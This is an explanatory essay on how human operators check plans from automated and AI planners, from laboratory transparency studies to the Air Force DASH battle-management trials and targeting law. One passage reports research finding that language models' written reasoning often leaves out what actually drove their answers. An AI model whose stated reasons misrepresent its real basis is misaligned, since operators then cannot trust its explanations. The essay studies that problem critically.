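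In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 50 missions with the simplest display and 50 with the fullest, with no option to switch. On another 50 missions, they chose between the two displays after viewing the map and the weights for six seconds and rating how hard the mission looked. In the second experiment, 88 different students had the simplest display by default and could click a button for the fullest at any time. They also completed a block of 50 missions with each display fixed.

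Students asked for the fullest display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. The rate varied widely between students. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for it and 12 asked every time.

Higher stakes had little effect on how often students asked for the fullest display. In the first experiment, they did so on 40% of the missions where a mistake cost more of their bonus and 37% of the others, which was not a significant difference. Apparent difficulty had a much clearer effect. On a scale from 1 to 10, students rated the difficulty of the missions on which they asked for more detail at 5.5 on average, and the others at 3.9.

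This is a reasonable way to use the display for getting help with a hard problem. It is less suitable for finding the planner's mistakes, because the recommendation can be wrong even when the mission looks easy. For example, if time has a weight of 80%, the operator only has to compare two arrival times. But if the planner has omitted a storm that changes which vehicle arrives first, its recommendation will be wrong, and the operator may see no reason to ask for more detail.

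Being able to ask for detail did not improve accuracy in either experiment. It raised the hit rate compared with the simplest display but had no significant effect on correct rejections or overall sensitivity. It gave no advantage over always showing the fullest display. In the first experiment, students reported a higher workload when they had to choose the display, perhaps because this added a decision to every mission. The second experiment, which measured workload after each mission, found no increase.

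The detail may still have helped on the missions where people asked for it. Those missions were probably harder, so comparing them directly with the rest would make the detail look less useful than it was. The first experiment was also a poor test, because even the fixed fullest display did not improve sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the six-second preview, or switching between displays from one mission to the next, had weakened that display's usual benefit. The second experiment removed both features and still showed no gain from letting people choose.

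Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people managing unmanned vehicles could ask for more detail, and did so on 68% of missions. They were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, but they decided faster and trusted the system more. Detail on request may therefore save time compared with making people go through every screen, but there is little evidence that it improves their choices.

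When the detail is hidden, an operator who never clicks the button can still check the vehicles against the map, but cannot use the quicker method of comparing the map with the hazards the planner counted. About a quarter of the students in the second experiment chose never to click it. Designers who want operators to notice a particular assumption should show it on the screen by default.

### Six experiments combined

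In the second experiment, sensitivity did not differ significantly overall between the fullest and simplest displays, although it had in earlier work with the same task. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore combined six of the team's experiments. They took the average difference between the two displays in each experiment, gave more weight to the more precise estimates, and allowed for the possibility that the true effect might vary between experiments.

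On average, the fullest display sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and raised hits, sensitivity, agreement bias, and ratings of trust and usability. Only the correct rejection rate did not change significantly.

People can become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones without rejecting more of the wrong ones. In an invented example, a planner makes 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones.

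| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | d′ | c | Good plans rejected | Bad plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 85% | 72% | 1.62 | −0.23 | 12 | 5.6 |
| Fullest | 90% | 72% | 1.86 | −0.35 | 8 | 5.6 |

With the fullest display, the operator accepts four more good plans and as many bad ones as before. The extra good plans raise sensitivity because they widen the gap between how often the operator accepts good plans and bad ones. They also raise agreement bias because the operator accepts more plans overall.

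Correct rejections did not change significantly, but a small gain or loss could have escaped notice. In each of the two newest experiments, a student saw only 10 wrong recommendations with each fixed display, compared with 40 right ones. At typical rates, this makes one student's correct rejection rate about three times as imprecise as the hit rate. Combining experiments reduces that problem but doesn't eliminate it. The six experiments also came from one research group and used almost the same task, so they don't rule out a different result with another kind of display, such as the IMPACT display that named specific uncertainties.

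The fullest display was better by most of the usual measures, including speed, workload, trust and d′. It would be a good choice for a base where operators keep rejecting sound plans and losing time. But a designer should not assume that showing more of the planner's working will expose more of its bad plans. If the main danger is that operators will accept a bad plan, the same display might do almost nothing to prevent it.

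A display meant to expose bad plans would have to make conflicts between the plan and the evidence easier to see. Software could correct some mistakes without the operator, and should do so if, for example, it can detect that the planner left out a storm shown on the map. The operator's attention is better kept for conflicts that the software can't resolve. The display could show the planner's weights next to the commander's latest order, or the weather report the planner used next to a newer message from a patrol. It could do this for both plans, even if the operator hadn't asked for more detail, so that the operator wouldn't choose Plan A just because Plan B had a fault.

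## Time pressure, other duties and the number of decisions

A display that shows the planner's weights next to the commander's latest order helps only if the operator has time to read both. In the Recommender task, correct decisions with the medium display took 18 seconds on average. If a proper check takes that long and a new pair of plans arrives every 30 seconds, checking alone takes 60% of the operator's time. Even a skilled operator cannot check every pair if they arrive every 15 seconds.

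A load of 60% leaves less slack than it seems, because pairs of plans rarely arrive at regular intervals. Suppose they arrive at random, once every 30 seconds on average, and each check takes exactly 18 seconds. A standard formula from queueing theory then gives an average wait of 13.5 seconds before the operator can start on a pair. If pairs arrive every 20 seconds on average, the load is 90% and the average wait is 81 seconds, which is a long time when the mission is to find a man who is walking away.

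Operators also have other work. The operator in the first scoring example rejects 13 of 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of 80 right ones. Suppose messages and monitoring take half of this operator's time, and the operator checks as many plans as possible and accepts the rest unread.

| New pair of plans every | Time needed to check them all | Share the operator can check | Wrong plans caught, out of 20 | Right choices in 100 |
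|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 30% | 100% | 13 | 85 |
| 30 seconds | 60% | 83% | 10.8 | 84.2 |
| 15 seconds | 120% | 42% | 5.4 | 82.1 |

At the fastest rate, the operator catches fewer than half as many wrong plans as at the slowest, but makes only about three fewer right choices in 100. The number of right choices falls so little because the operator also stops rejecting good plans. A commander who looked only at that number could easily miss that the operator had stopped doing most of the checking.

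### Deciding in less time

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in a task like the Recommender's. With 12 seconds, participants used the automated advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Showing more of the planner's working improved accuracy but did not protect people from the effects of the shorter time.

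Twelve seconds is not unreasonably short for this kind of task, since students in the experiment on confidence labels averaged about that with the simplest display. But many of their decisions must have taken longer, probably those with several hazards to add up, where a mistake in the planner's working is hard to spot.

People also rely on automation more when they are short of time. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found this in a simulated drone task, where participants searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. Relying on the recommendation can be the right response, since an operator who has had no time to look at the map has no better guide, but the operator's approval then adds nothing to the planner's choice.

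### Choosing which plans to check

An operator who can't check everything could concentrate on the plans where a mistake would do the most harm. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found some evidence that people do this. Participants lost money each time they used a calculator to verify a decision aid's advice. When the stakes were high, they still checked more and caught more wrong advice, but their workload was also higher. Tatasciore and colleagues, as described earlier, found no effect of stakes on accuracy.

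Even if people respond to stakes, they do not get more time. An operator who spends 40 seconds on a dangerous choice when pairs of plans arrive every 30 seconds will have to hurry the next choice or skip it.

Participants whose display showed more of the aid's working used the calculator less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was about the same. Loft and colleagues count less checking as a benefit because it saved time. That is reasonable if the display already contains what people would have calculated. It would be much less welcome if operators also stopped making checks that rely on outside evidence, such as asking a patrol about the weather.

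Operators also have to judge which of their own decisions are doubtful, and fatigue may affect this judgement before it affects the decisions. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 36 active-duty military personnel who stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They searched sonar images of the seabed for threats, first without help while alert, and then in three sessions with software that highlighted possible targets. The software missed some targets and highlighted some harmless objects, and its error rate did not change between sessions.

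Detection accuracy stayed stable across the three sessions with the software. But as participants tired, their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. In real searches of this kind, an operator's confidence rating helps determine what the navy sends to investigate a possible threat, so a misleading rating can do harm even if the operator finds as many threats as before.

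The experiment didn't test tired people without the software, so it can't show whether the software kept their accuracy up. Trust may also have fallen because people saw more of the software's mistakes, not because they were tired. Searching for objects is a different task from choosing a plan, but if the same pattern holds for plans, a tired operator could make as many right choices as usual while getting worse at knowing which choices need a second look.

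### Two systems at once

Overlapping tasks can be harder than the same tasks done one after another. In the first experiment in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students worked with two kinds of software. One recommended vehicles as Plan A and Plan B, and students had to consider later information that could change which vehicle was best. The other kept a ship on a set path, and students had to judge when to step in. They handled either one system at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks.

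When students handled two systems at once instead of one, their average workload score rose from 39.8 to 48.3, and their ratings of their own situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6. Awareness was lower with two different systems (15.1) than with two of the same kind (18.2). When students handled one system at a time, alternating between the two kinds made no significant difference to awareness.

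These scores come from questionnaires that only 12 people filled in, and Xu and colleagues did not report accuracy for this experiment. In a second experiment, 22 students chose correctly about 75% of the time when the systems showed only their results, and 82% when the systems also showed how they had reached them. The students' workload was also lower when they saw this reasoning. They already had the formulas for scoring the vehicles, so part of the benefit was probably that they no longer had to do the calculations themselves.

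### How often to offer a new plan

Designers can control some of the pressure, because they decide how often the planner prompts operators for a decision. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) prompted operators of OPS-USERS, the planner for search and tracking missions, to consider a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning raised workload, measured as the share of time the operator was busy, and the system as a whole performed worse.

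Operators initiated some of the replanning themselves. They could ask for a new schedule at any time, and some ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports that about 35% of participants found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". An operator who thinks this has a reason to keep asking for new schedules, so frequent replanning may result from unsuitable plans as well as cause poor performance.

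At least a third of the operators had ignored the preset intervals between prompts, so *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) let people set their own. Each of 29 participants completed three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants could turn a dial to any interval from 1 to 360 seconds, or switch the prompts off.

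Participants used the dial in 62% of missions, but the starting value still influenced them. The table leaves out the 10 of 87 missions in which they switched the prompts off at some point. The average for each mission accounts for how long each setting was in use.

| Starting interval | Participants who never changed it, out of 29 | Median of the average intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 30 seconds |
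| 45 seconds | 13 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 | 93 seconds |

The starting interval did not significantly affect how often participants opened a new schedule or how busy they were. But when the prompts began at 30 seconds, participants found fewer targets and tracked them for less of the time, which the number of replans doesn't seem to explain. Frequent prompts may do harm by distracting people from other work, even when they don't act on the prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

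The best interval also depends on the mission's goal. Participants destroyed the most hostile targets when prompts began at 45 seconds. Maere and Clare (2010) report in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that with more replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well.

Clare, Maere and Cummings conclude that the dial let people regulate their workload, because busy time depended on the interval in the earlier experiment but not in the one with the dial. This is plausible, but the conclusion rests on comparing two separate experiments, and 16 of the 29 participants had already taken part in an earlier experiment with the same system. The dial did not improve overall performance.

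If an operator ignores a prompt in OPS-USERS, the vehicles still have a working schedule. In the two-plan task, the vehicles wait for a decision, so the same overload would leave them idle or push the operator to accept plans without reading them.

### Supervising a group instead of its members

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how often each vehicle needs a decision. If each one needs a choice between two plans every six minutes, an operator with 12 vehicles gets a new pair of plans every 30 seconds on average, and an operator with 24 gets one every 15 seconds. To add vehicles without overloading the operator, a designer has to reduce the number of choices per vehicle. OPS-USERS does this by having the operator approve a list of tasks for the whole team. The vehicles can then swap tasks without the operator's approval, as long as the swap doesn't make the overall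 plan worse.

In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), one operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated aircraft. Each group searched a city for the best site within 500 metres, moved there and then chose another. The groups chose sites much as a bee colony chooses a new hive. Individual aircraft reported the sites they found and how good each one was, and the group settled on a site after enough aircraft had identified it. The operator could influence the choice, and had to prevent two groups from moving to the same site.

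The researchers compared a display of every individual aircraft with one that showed only the state of each group. The group display led to better performance, and operators with different abilities did about equally well with it. This makes sense because the operator was supervising eight group decisions, and it is hard to tell from the positions of 800 aircraft what a group is about to decide.

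However, an operator using a group display can no longer check which aircraft supplied the reports. The display can still show that a group favours a poor site, or that two groups favour the same one. The software looked for agreement among an estimated 30% of a group, or 60 aircraft. If those 60 all had the same sensor fault, the display would show strong support for a bad site. Icons for individual aircraft might not expose the fault either, but they could show that all the reports came from the same part of the city.

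The evidence for group displays is also more mixed than that result suggests. A follow-up, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), combined two displays with two decision models and found that no single combination was best. It also mentions an earlier experiment in which group displays worked worse than individual ones when people had to guide a swarm towards some places and away from others.

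The follow-up also summarises a study in which people guided a group's choice of site by placing beacons. Light guidance worked best when the group had reliable information, and heavy guidance worked best when the information was wrong or incomplete. This is a problem for a group display, because the operator most needs to intervene when the reports behind it are bad. Better group software can partly help. In another study summarised there, a decision model that corrected for a bias caused by the environment was slower without an operator, but made 57% more accurate decisions on hard choices. With an operator, it needed less intervention.

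### Ways to reduce the load

The dial was a direct test of one remedy, letting operators set the pace, and it seems to have steadied their workload without improving results. The alternatives all have drawbacks, and these experiments provide mostly indirect evidence for them.

The simplest way to reduce the load is to give each operator fewer vehicles. Going from 24 vehicles to 12 in the earlier example cuts the load from 120% to 60%, but it takes twice as many operators, which defeats much of the purpose of the planner. The operators also have to coordinate if their vehicles share a search area or a refuelling point. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2013) ask whether a team achieves as much as the sum of its members' efforts. The experiments on replanning and on large groups can't show this, because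 each had a single operator. A second operator could instead check the same plans as the first, which might catch more mistakes but would not give either of them more time.

Batching means holding plans back and presenting several together. Ten pairs every five minutes still need 180 seconds of checking, so the load remains 60%. The operator does get an uninterrupted period for other duties, and the results from Xu and colleagues give some reason to think that separating tasks in this way would help. But batching also delays the checks. If the pairs are ready at regular intervals, each waits about two and a half minutes on average for its batch to be presented, and longer if it isn't checked first. By then, the fog or the vehicles may have moved.

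A minimum decision time would stop operators from accepting a plan the moment it appears. Tatasciore and Loft's participants did better with 25 seconds than with 12, which is a reason to guarantee enough time, but an operator can wait out a timer without reading anything. A minimum also creates a backlog if plans arrive too fast. With a minimum of 18 seconds and a new pair every 15, the operator falls three seconds further behind with each pair and is 12 minutes behind after an hour.

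The last option is to delegate low-stakes choices to the planner in advance. If half the choices in the 15-second example are minor, the operator has to make one only every 30 seconds. OPS-USERS already partly does this, since it schedules refuelling, but not attacks, without asking the operator. But Cummings and colleagues didn't vary that division of work in their experiment, so their results don't show how much time it saved or how many mistakes it let through.

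Delegation also requires somebody to decide beforehand which choices are minor, and the stakes can change during a mission. Sending a boat back to refuel is usually routine, but not if it is the only vehicle watching the waterline and the man has just disappeared near the pier. The operator could reserve the boat until the search is over, but would have to think of this before the planner sends it home.

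## When recent AI models write the plans

An operator could tell a language model in plain English to keep the boat at the waterline until someone has found the man. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can write a plan in response to an order given as a sentence. With OPS-USERS, operators could only choose from a preset list of five priorities. US Army researchers gave an early demonstration of the newer approach in 2024 with COA-GPT, which used a language model to draft courses of action (the military term for candidate plans) and revise them after a commander's comments.

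The drawback is that a language model's plan may come with no stated weights to question. Anyone who has an optimiser's weights and inputs can repeat its calculation. A language model produces a plan using billions of internal numbers, and no single one of them sets the weight of time at, say, 0.7.

Some designs avoid this problem by having the language model turn the commander's order into weights for an optimiser, which then does the planning. The operator can read the weights and decide whether they match the order, which is much easier than checking a model that writes the plan itself.

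### What the written reasons are worth

The display in the Recommender task showed the planner's actual calculation, so a storm missing from the calculation was also missing from the graph. A language model explains its plan by writing more text. It might write that the aircraft will stay clear of the storm even if the storm had no effect on the plan, because sentences like that are common in plans.

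An operator can check a model's statement that its route avoids a storm against the map, but this tests the plan only indirectly. If the route goes through the storm, the statement is false and the plan needs closer checking, though the aircraft may still be the better choice. If the statement is true, the operator still doesn't know whether the model allowed for the wind, the fuel or the commander's order.

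In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, one of Anthropic's own models mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%.

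Those models date from early 2025, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from planning a search, so the percentages may not apply to a planner. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general reason for concern from Thore Graepel, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A language model produces its intermediate steps by the same process as its answer, he points out, so the steps may be an explanation made up afterwards. He wants a separate part of the system to test each step against evidence.

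Written reasons can still give the operator a list of assumptions to check, even if those assumptions had no effect on the plan.

Designers can also apply the researchers' method to plans, by deleting the storm from the inputs and asking for the plan again. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so designers would have to run each version several times. If the model picks the aircraft in nine runs out of ten both with and without the storm, the storm makes little difference, even if the explanation lists it as a reason. Twenty runs of eight seconds each take nearly three minutes, so this makes more sense as a test before the software enters service than as a check during an operation, when a man may be walking away from the pier.

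### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been testing AI planning tools with military crews since April 2025 in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Each event lasts about two weeks. Software teams write tools at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control station, use them in simulated combat. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes the scheme the events follow, which divides command and control into 52 decisions. The crews' work differed from the two-plan task because it involved bombers, warships and satellites, but they also had to judge machine-made plans.

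| Event | Decision the tools supported | Speed and number of options | Published figures on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about a target or other object | Seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions | Errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon system to use | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes by hand | Errors similar to people's; about 70% valid for one tool |
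| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to build the full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes by hand | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time one used to take, by one captain's account | None |

According to Joint Base San Antonio, four industry teams and one military team took part in DASH 1, and six industry teams and one military team took part in each of the other three. The performance figures for DASH 1 come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The crew in DASH 1 worked through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with the tools, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

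Estimates of the speed-up in DASH 2 vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of about 400 times as many plans per minute, since the AI produced ten plans in eight seconds and the humans produced three in 16 minutes.

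Neither number includes the time to check the plans. If a crew checks all ten, the tool saves time only if each check takes less than about 95 seconds. If the crew checks only the top two, each check can take almost eight minutes. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). At 18 seconds each, as in the Recommender task, reading 6,000 solutions would take 30 hours. In practice the crew sees the top of a ranked list, so the ranking is in effect a recommendation.

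### Plans that would not have worked

Some of the DASH 2 plans were unusable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Every item in such a plan can be real, available and within range, so to spot the mistake a battle manager has to know how the weapon finds its target and consider the weather.

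Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks. The Department of War's account supports him to some extent, since one correction to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. But a fault that one correction can remove also affects many plans at once, so even having 300 options doesn't help much if the tool ignored the cloud in all of them. If 30% of a tool's plans are invalid and the faults are unrelated, two plans will both be invalid 9% of the time. If the same missing rule ruins both, the figure can be as high as 30%, at which point the operator gets no benefit from the second plan.

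The people were not always in a good position to notice. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, though he liked getting options he would not have thought of. But if nobody on the crew would have thought of an option, nobody on the crew is likely to know how to check it. The tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. Like the trust ratings in earlier experiments, this confidence isn't evidence that they chose better.

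### How much the 97% figure means

In DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people made, Ohlund reports in Henley's Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The release doesn't define either term. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force, which ran the experiment, also judged the plans. That is normal for a military trial, but without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a plan failed because it would have lost an aircraft or because it left out a tanker.

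The comparison also favoured the software. It compared the best of several tools with the typical human result, and Henley gives no figures for the other tools. The company behind the best one had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The crews got the same 20 or so pages to read, then had an hour for problems that mixed air, space and electronic warfare, while the organisers deliberately kept them under stress. Most had trained only for air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

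A human success rate of 48% also makes the earlier results less reassuring. If crews did about as badly in the first two events, software errors "on par with human error" could mean about half the plans were bad.

The biggest gap is weather, which the simulation could not fully handle, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. We can therefore infer little from the 97% about whether the best tool would have avoided Claude's choice of an infrared weapon under cloud. Ohlund also said that his team saw no "hallucinations", but that term usually means invented or irrelevant output and would not normally cover a real weapon with the wrong sensor.

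First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point to build from. Using the tool this way is sensible if the operator can edit the plan and knows which parts are wrong. An operator who can only accept Plan A or Plan B needs a finished plan because they can't correct either one.

None of these accounts reports how many unusable plans the crews caught. The experiments compared the tools' plans with people's plans, so a tool can score 97% even if its users accept all the unusable plans in the other 3%.

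### Linked tools, and the question of language models

The Air Force combined the three kinds of tool in May 2026, in an event called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting aircraft and timing. Each could come from a different company. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes crews who acted as expert evaluators and gave their criticisms to the developers sitting behind them. The number and quality of plans rose in the second week, but the release gives no error rates. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the analysis was still going on.

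Error rates matter even more when tools are linked, because mistakes accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and a mistake in any of them spoils the plan, about 73% of the plans will be sound. The third tool might build an excellent plan around a target that the first one got wrong, and the operator would see only the finished plan.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions and generated courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). The rules of engagement changed during the scenario, which made it a harder test in at least one way. New software measured the crews' performance in real time, with and without the tools, but the article does not give the measurements.

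It is unclear how much of this concerns language models, because the Air Force has kept most of the companies anonymous. Ohlund said hallucinations are a particular risk with language models unfamiliar with military jargon, which suggests that some teams used them, but his description of "a single algorithm fix" in DASH 2 sounds more like ordinary code. One company, Raft, has identified itself. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* describes two linked products, a platform that includes large language models and a separate "decision engine" called StarSage. Raft claims that StarSage identified and responded to hostile formations correctly 99% of the time, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't establish that a language model wrote any of the plans. The DASH results are best read as evidence about recent AI planning tools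 in general.

### What the person approves

Air Force officers say that a person will always make the final decision, but that person has less and less left to decide. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "in the loop" for a person who helps to prepare the decision. "On the loop" means that the computer makes all the recommendations, then sorts and ranks them, and the person makes some final decisions. By that definition, an operator who chooses between two machine-made plans is on the loop.

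The person who makes the final decision may not have used the tool. An air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the aim is to give the right commander a "menu of decisions". That commander would see a few finished options and would have to rely on the battle manager having noticed the cloud.

GURU, a system from the Californian company MSBAI, is closer to the two-plan task because it includes control of simulated teams of up to 200 aircraft. Grosvenor and colleagues write that it is designed so that a person sets the aims and limits, approves "consequential actions" and can override the system. How much control the person has depends on which actions count as consequential. If each of 200 aircraft needed one approval an hour, a new request would arrive every 18 seconds on average. Requiring approval for only a few kinds of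 action would make the load manageable, but the aircraft would then take most actions without anyone reviewing them first.

### Checking the plan and ignoring the reasons

Much of a plan can be tested without reading its explanation. For example, a route's length can be checked against the aircraft's fuel capacity, whether a person or a machine wrote the plan. GURU works on this principle. A learned model proposes an action, a rule checker rejects it if it breaks a hard limit, and a simulation or other method that engineers have already validated determines whether it is physically sound.

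Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that makes GURU and argue against leaving consequential safety decisions to language models, so they are not neutral. They offer some evidence that outside checking need not reduce accuracy. In a test on the risk of collisions in orbit, a learned model supervised by validated orbital calculations did better than four other methods, including language models trained for the task. However, orbits are unusually predictable, unlike a search along a foggy shore.

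An invented mission illustrates the check. A language model proposes sending an aircraft to an area 60 km away to search with an infrared camera for 50 minutes from a height of 600 metres and then return. The model's explanation reads: "The aircraft has ample fuel, and its infrared camera is well suited to finding a person." The aircraft flies at 120 km/h in still air but has a 30 km/h tailwind on the way out.

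A simple simulator calculates the times. The aircraft's ground speed is 150 km/h on the way out and 90 km/h on the way back, so the two legs take 24 and 40 minutes. With the search, the flight lasts 114 minutes. The rule checker then compares the plan with the limits.

| Check | The plan | The limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 114 minutes of flight plus a 20-minute reserve, 134 in all | Fuel for 132 minutes | Fails by 2 minutes |
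| Radio range | 60 km | 80 km | Passes |
| Timing | Arrives after 24 minutes | 30 minutes | Passes |
| Airspace | Passes 1.2 km from a no-fly zone | At least 1 km | Passes |
| Sensor | Camera at 600 metres | Below the cloud, which starts at 300 metres | Fails |

In still air, each leg would take 30 minutes and the whole flight, with the reserve, 130 minutes. "Ample fuel" would then have been roughly true, and the sentence gives no sign that the model did not account for the wind. The sentence about the camera is also reasonable as a general remark about infrared cameras. It is the same kind of mistake as the one Claude described.

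Cutting the search to 48 minutes fixes the fuel problem. The cloud is harder to deal with. The aircraft can fly at 250 metres, but its camera then covers a strip of ground only 250/600 as wide, so a full search would take 120 minutes instead of 50. In 48 minutes it would cover 40% of the area. The corrected plan passes every check but is much worse than the one the model described.

Software can calculate that 40%, but a person still has to decide whether it is enough. That depends on where the man is likely to have gone, whether the boat would do better, and what else the aircraft might have to do in the next two hours. The new plan also uses all the fuel outside the reserve, so a slightly stronger wind would force the aircraft to use some of the reserve. A commander might accept that risk when searching for a drowning man, but should not on a routine patrol.

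The checker can also be wrong. It would miss the cloud if it used the same faulty weather feed as the model, and it could reject a good route if its data still included an expired no-fly zone, so the operator needs to see why it rejected a plan. It also tests only what someone has written a rule for. The DASH 2 developers had not accounted for the effect of cloud on sensors in their tool, and they might have left it out of a checker too. A separate checker at least lets other people, such as weapons specialists, add the rule once for every tool.

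Automatic checks also change which faults are left for the operator to find. Suppose a model writes 100 plans and 30 are bad, 24 of them because of faults that the checker covers. The checker rejects those 24, leaving 76 plans, 6 of them bad. The share of bad plans has dropped from 30% to about 8%, but every bad plan that remains has passed every check. People also check less when a planner is usually right, and a row of green ticks beside each plan would probably make them check even less. It would help to list next to the ticks what the software did not test, such as whether the commander still wants this search.

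## When a plan includes the use of force

The search plans described so far only move vehicles and sensors. If the operator picks the worse plan, the vehicles may arrive late or miss the man near the pier, but the operator can often send another vehicle. Some planners also propose attacks. OPS-USERS scheduled an armed aircraft to destroy hostile targets, and the tools in the second DASH event ranked weapons. When a plan could kill people, the law of armed conflict requires someone to make judgements beyond comparing it with another plan.

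### Plans that move sensors and plans that lead to an attack

The important question is what the operator's click authorises, not whether the vehicle is armed. In OPS-USERS, accepting a schedule only put the armed aircraft in position, and an attack needed a separate approval. In another system, a single click might approve both searching the coast road for a truck and destroying it. The operator would then be authorising an attack before anyone had found the truck or seen who was near it.

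A choice between sensor plans can affect a later decision to attack. Suppose a drone photographs a truck once from three kilometres away under Plan A, but circles it for five minutes under Plan B. Plan A is faster, but whoever later decides whether to attack will know much less about the truck. An operator who sees the choice only as a search problem may not realise this.

In this invented example, the operator authorises an attack by clicking on a plan. A camera has detected a truck at a warehouse, and image-recognition software has labelled it a rocket launcher. The planner offers two plans for destroying the truck.

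| | Plan A: attack at the warehouse | Plan B: attack on the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the attack | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Chance of destroying the truck | 90% | 60% |
| Expected civilian deaths | 4 | 1 |

### What the law requires someone to judge

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Australia has ratified it. The United States has not, but it accepts the basic duties as binding customary law. These duties already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, even though no treaty deals specifically with such weapons.

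| Duty | What someone must judge | What the two-plan display leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 51) | Whether the truck is a military target | Any evidence about the truck besides the software's label |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | What destroying this truck would achieve |
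| Precautions (Article 57) | Whether there is a feasible way to verify the target better or reduce civilian harm | Options in neither plan, such as a closer look or a smaller weapon |

Comparing the plans does not help with distinction, because both involve attacking the same truck. If it is carrying drainage pipes, either plan would mean attacking a civilian vehicle. An honest mistake does not automatically break the law, since lawyers judge the decision on the information reasonably available at the time. But Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If a patrol 300 metres away could have looked at the truck, having carefully compared arrival times would not be much of a defence for the operator.

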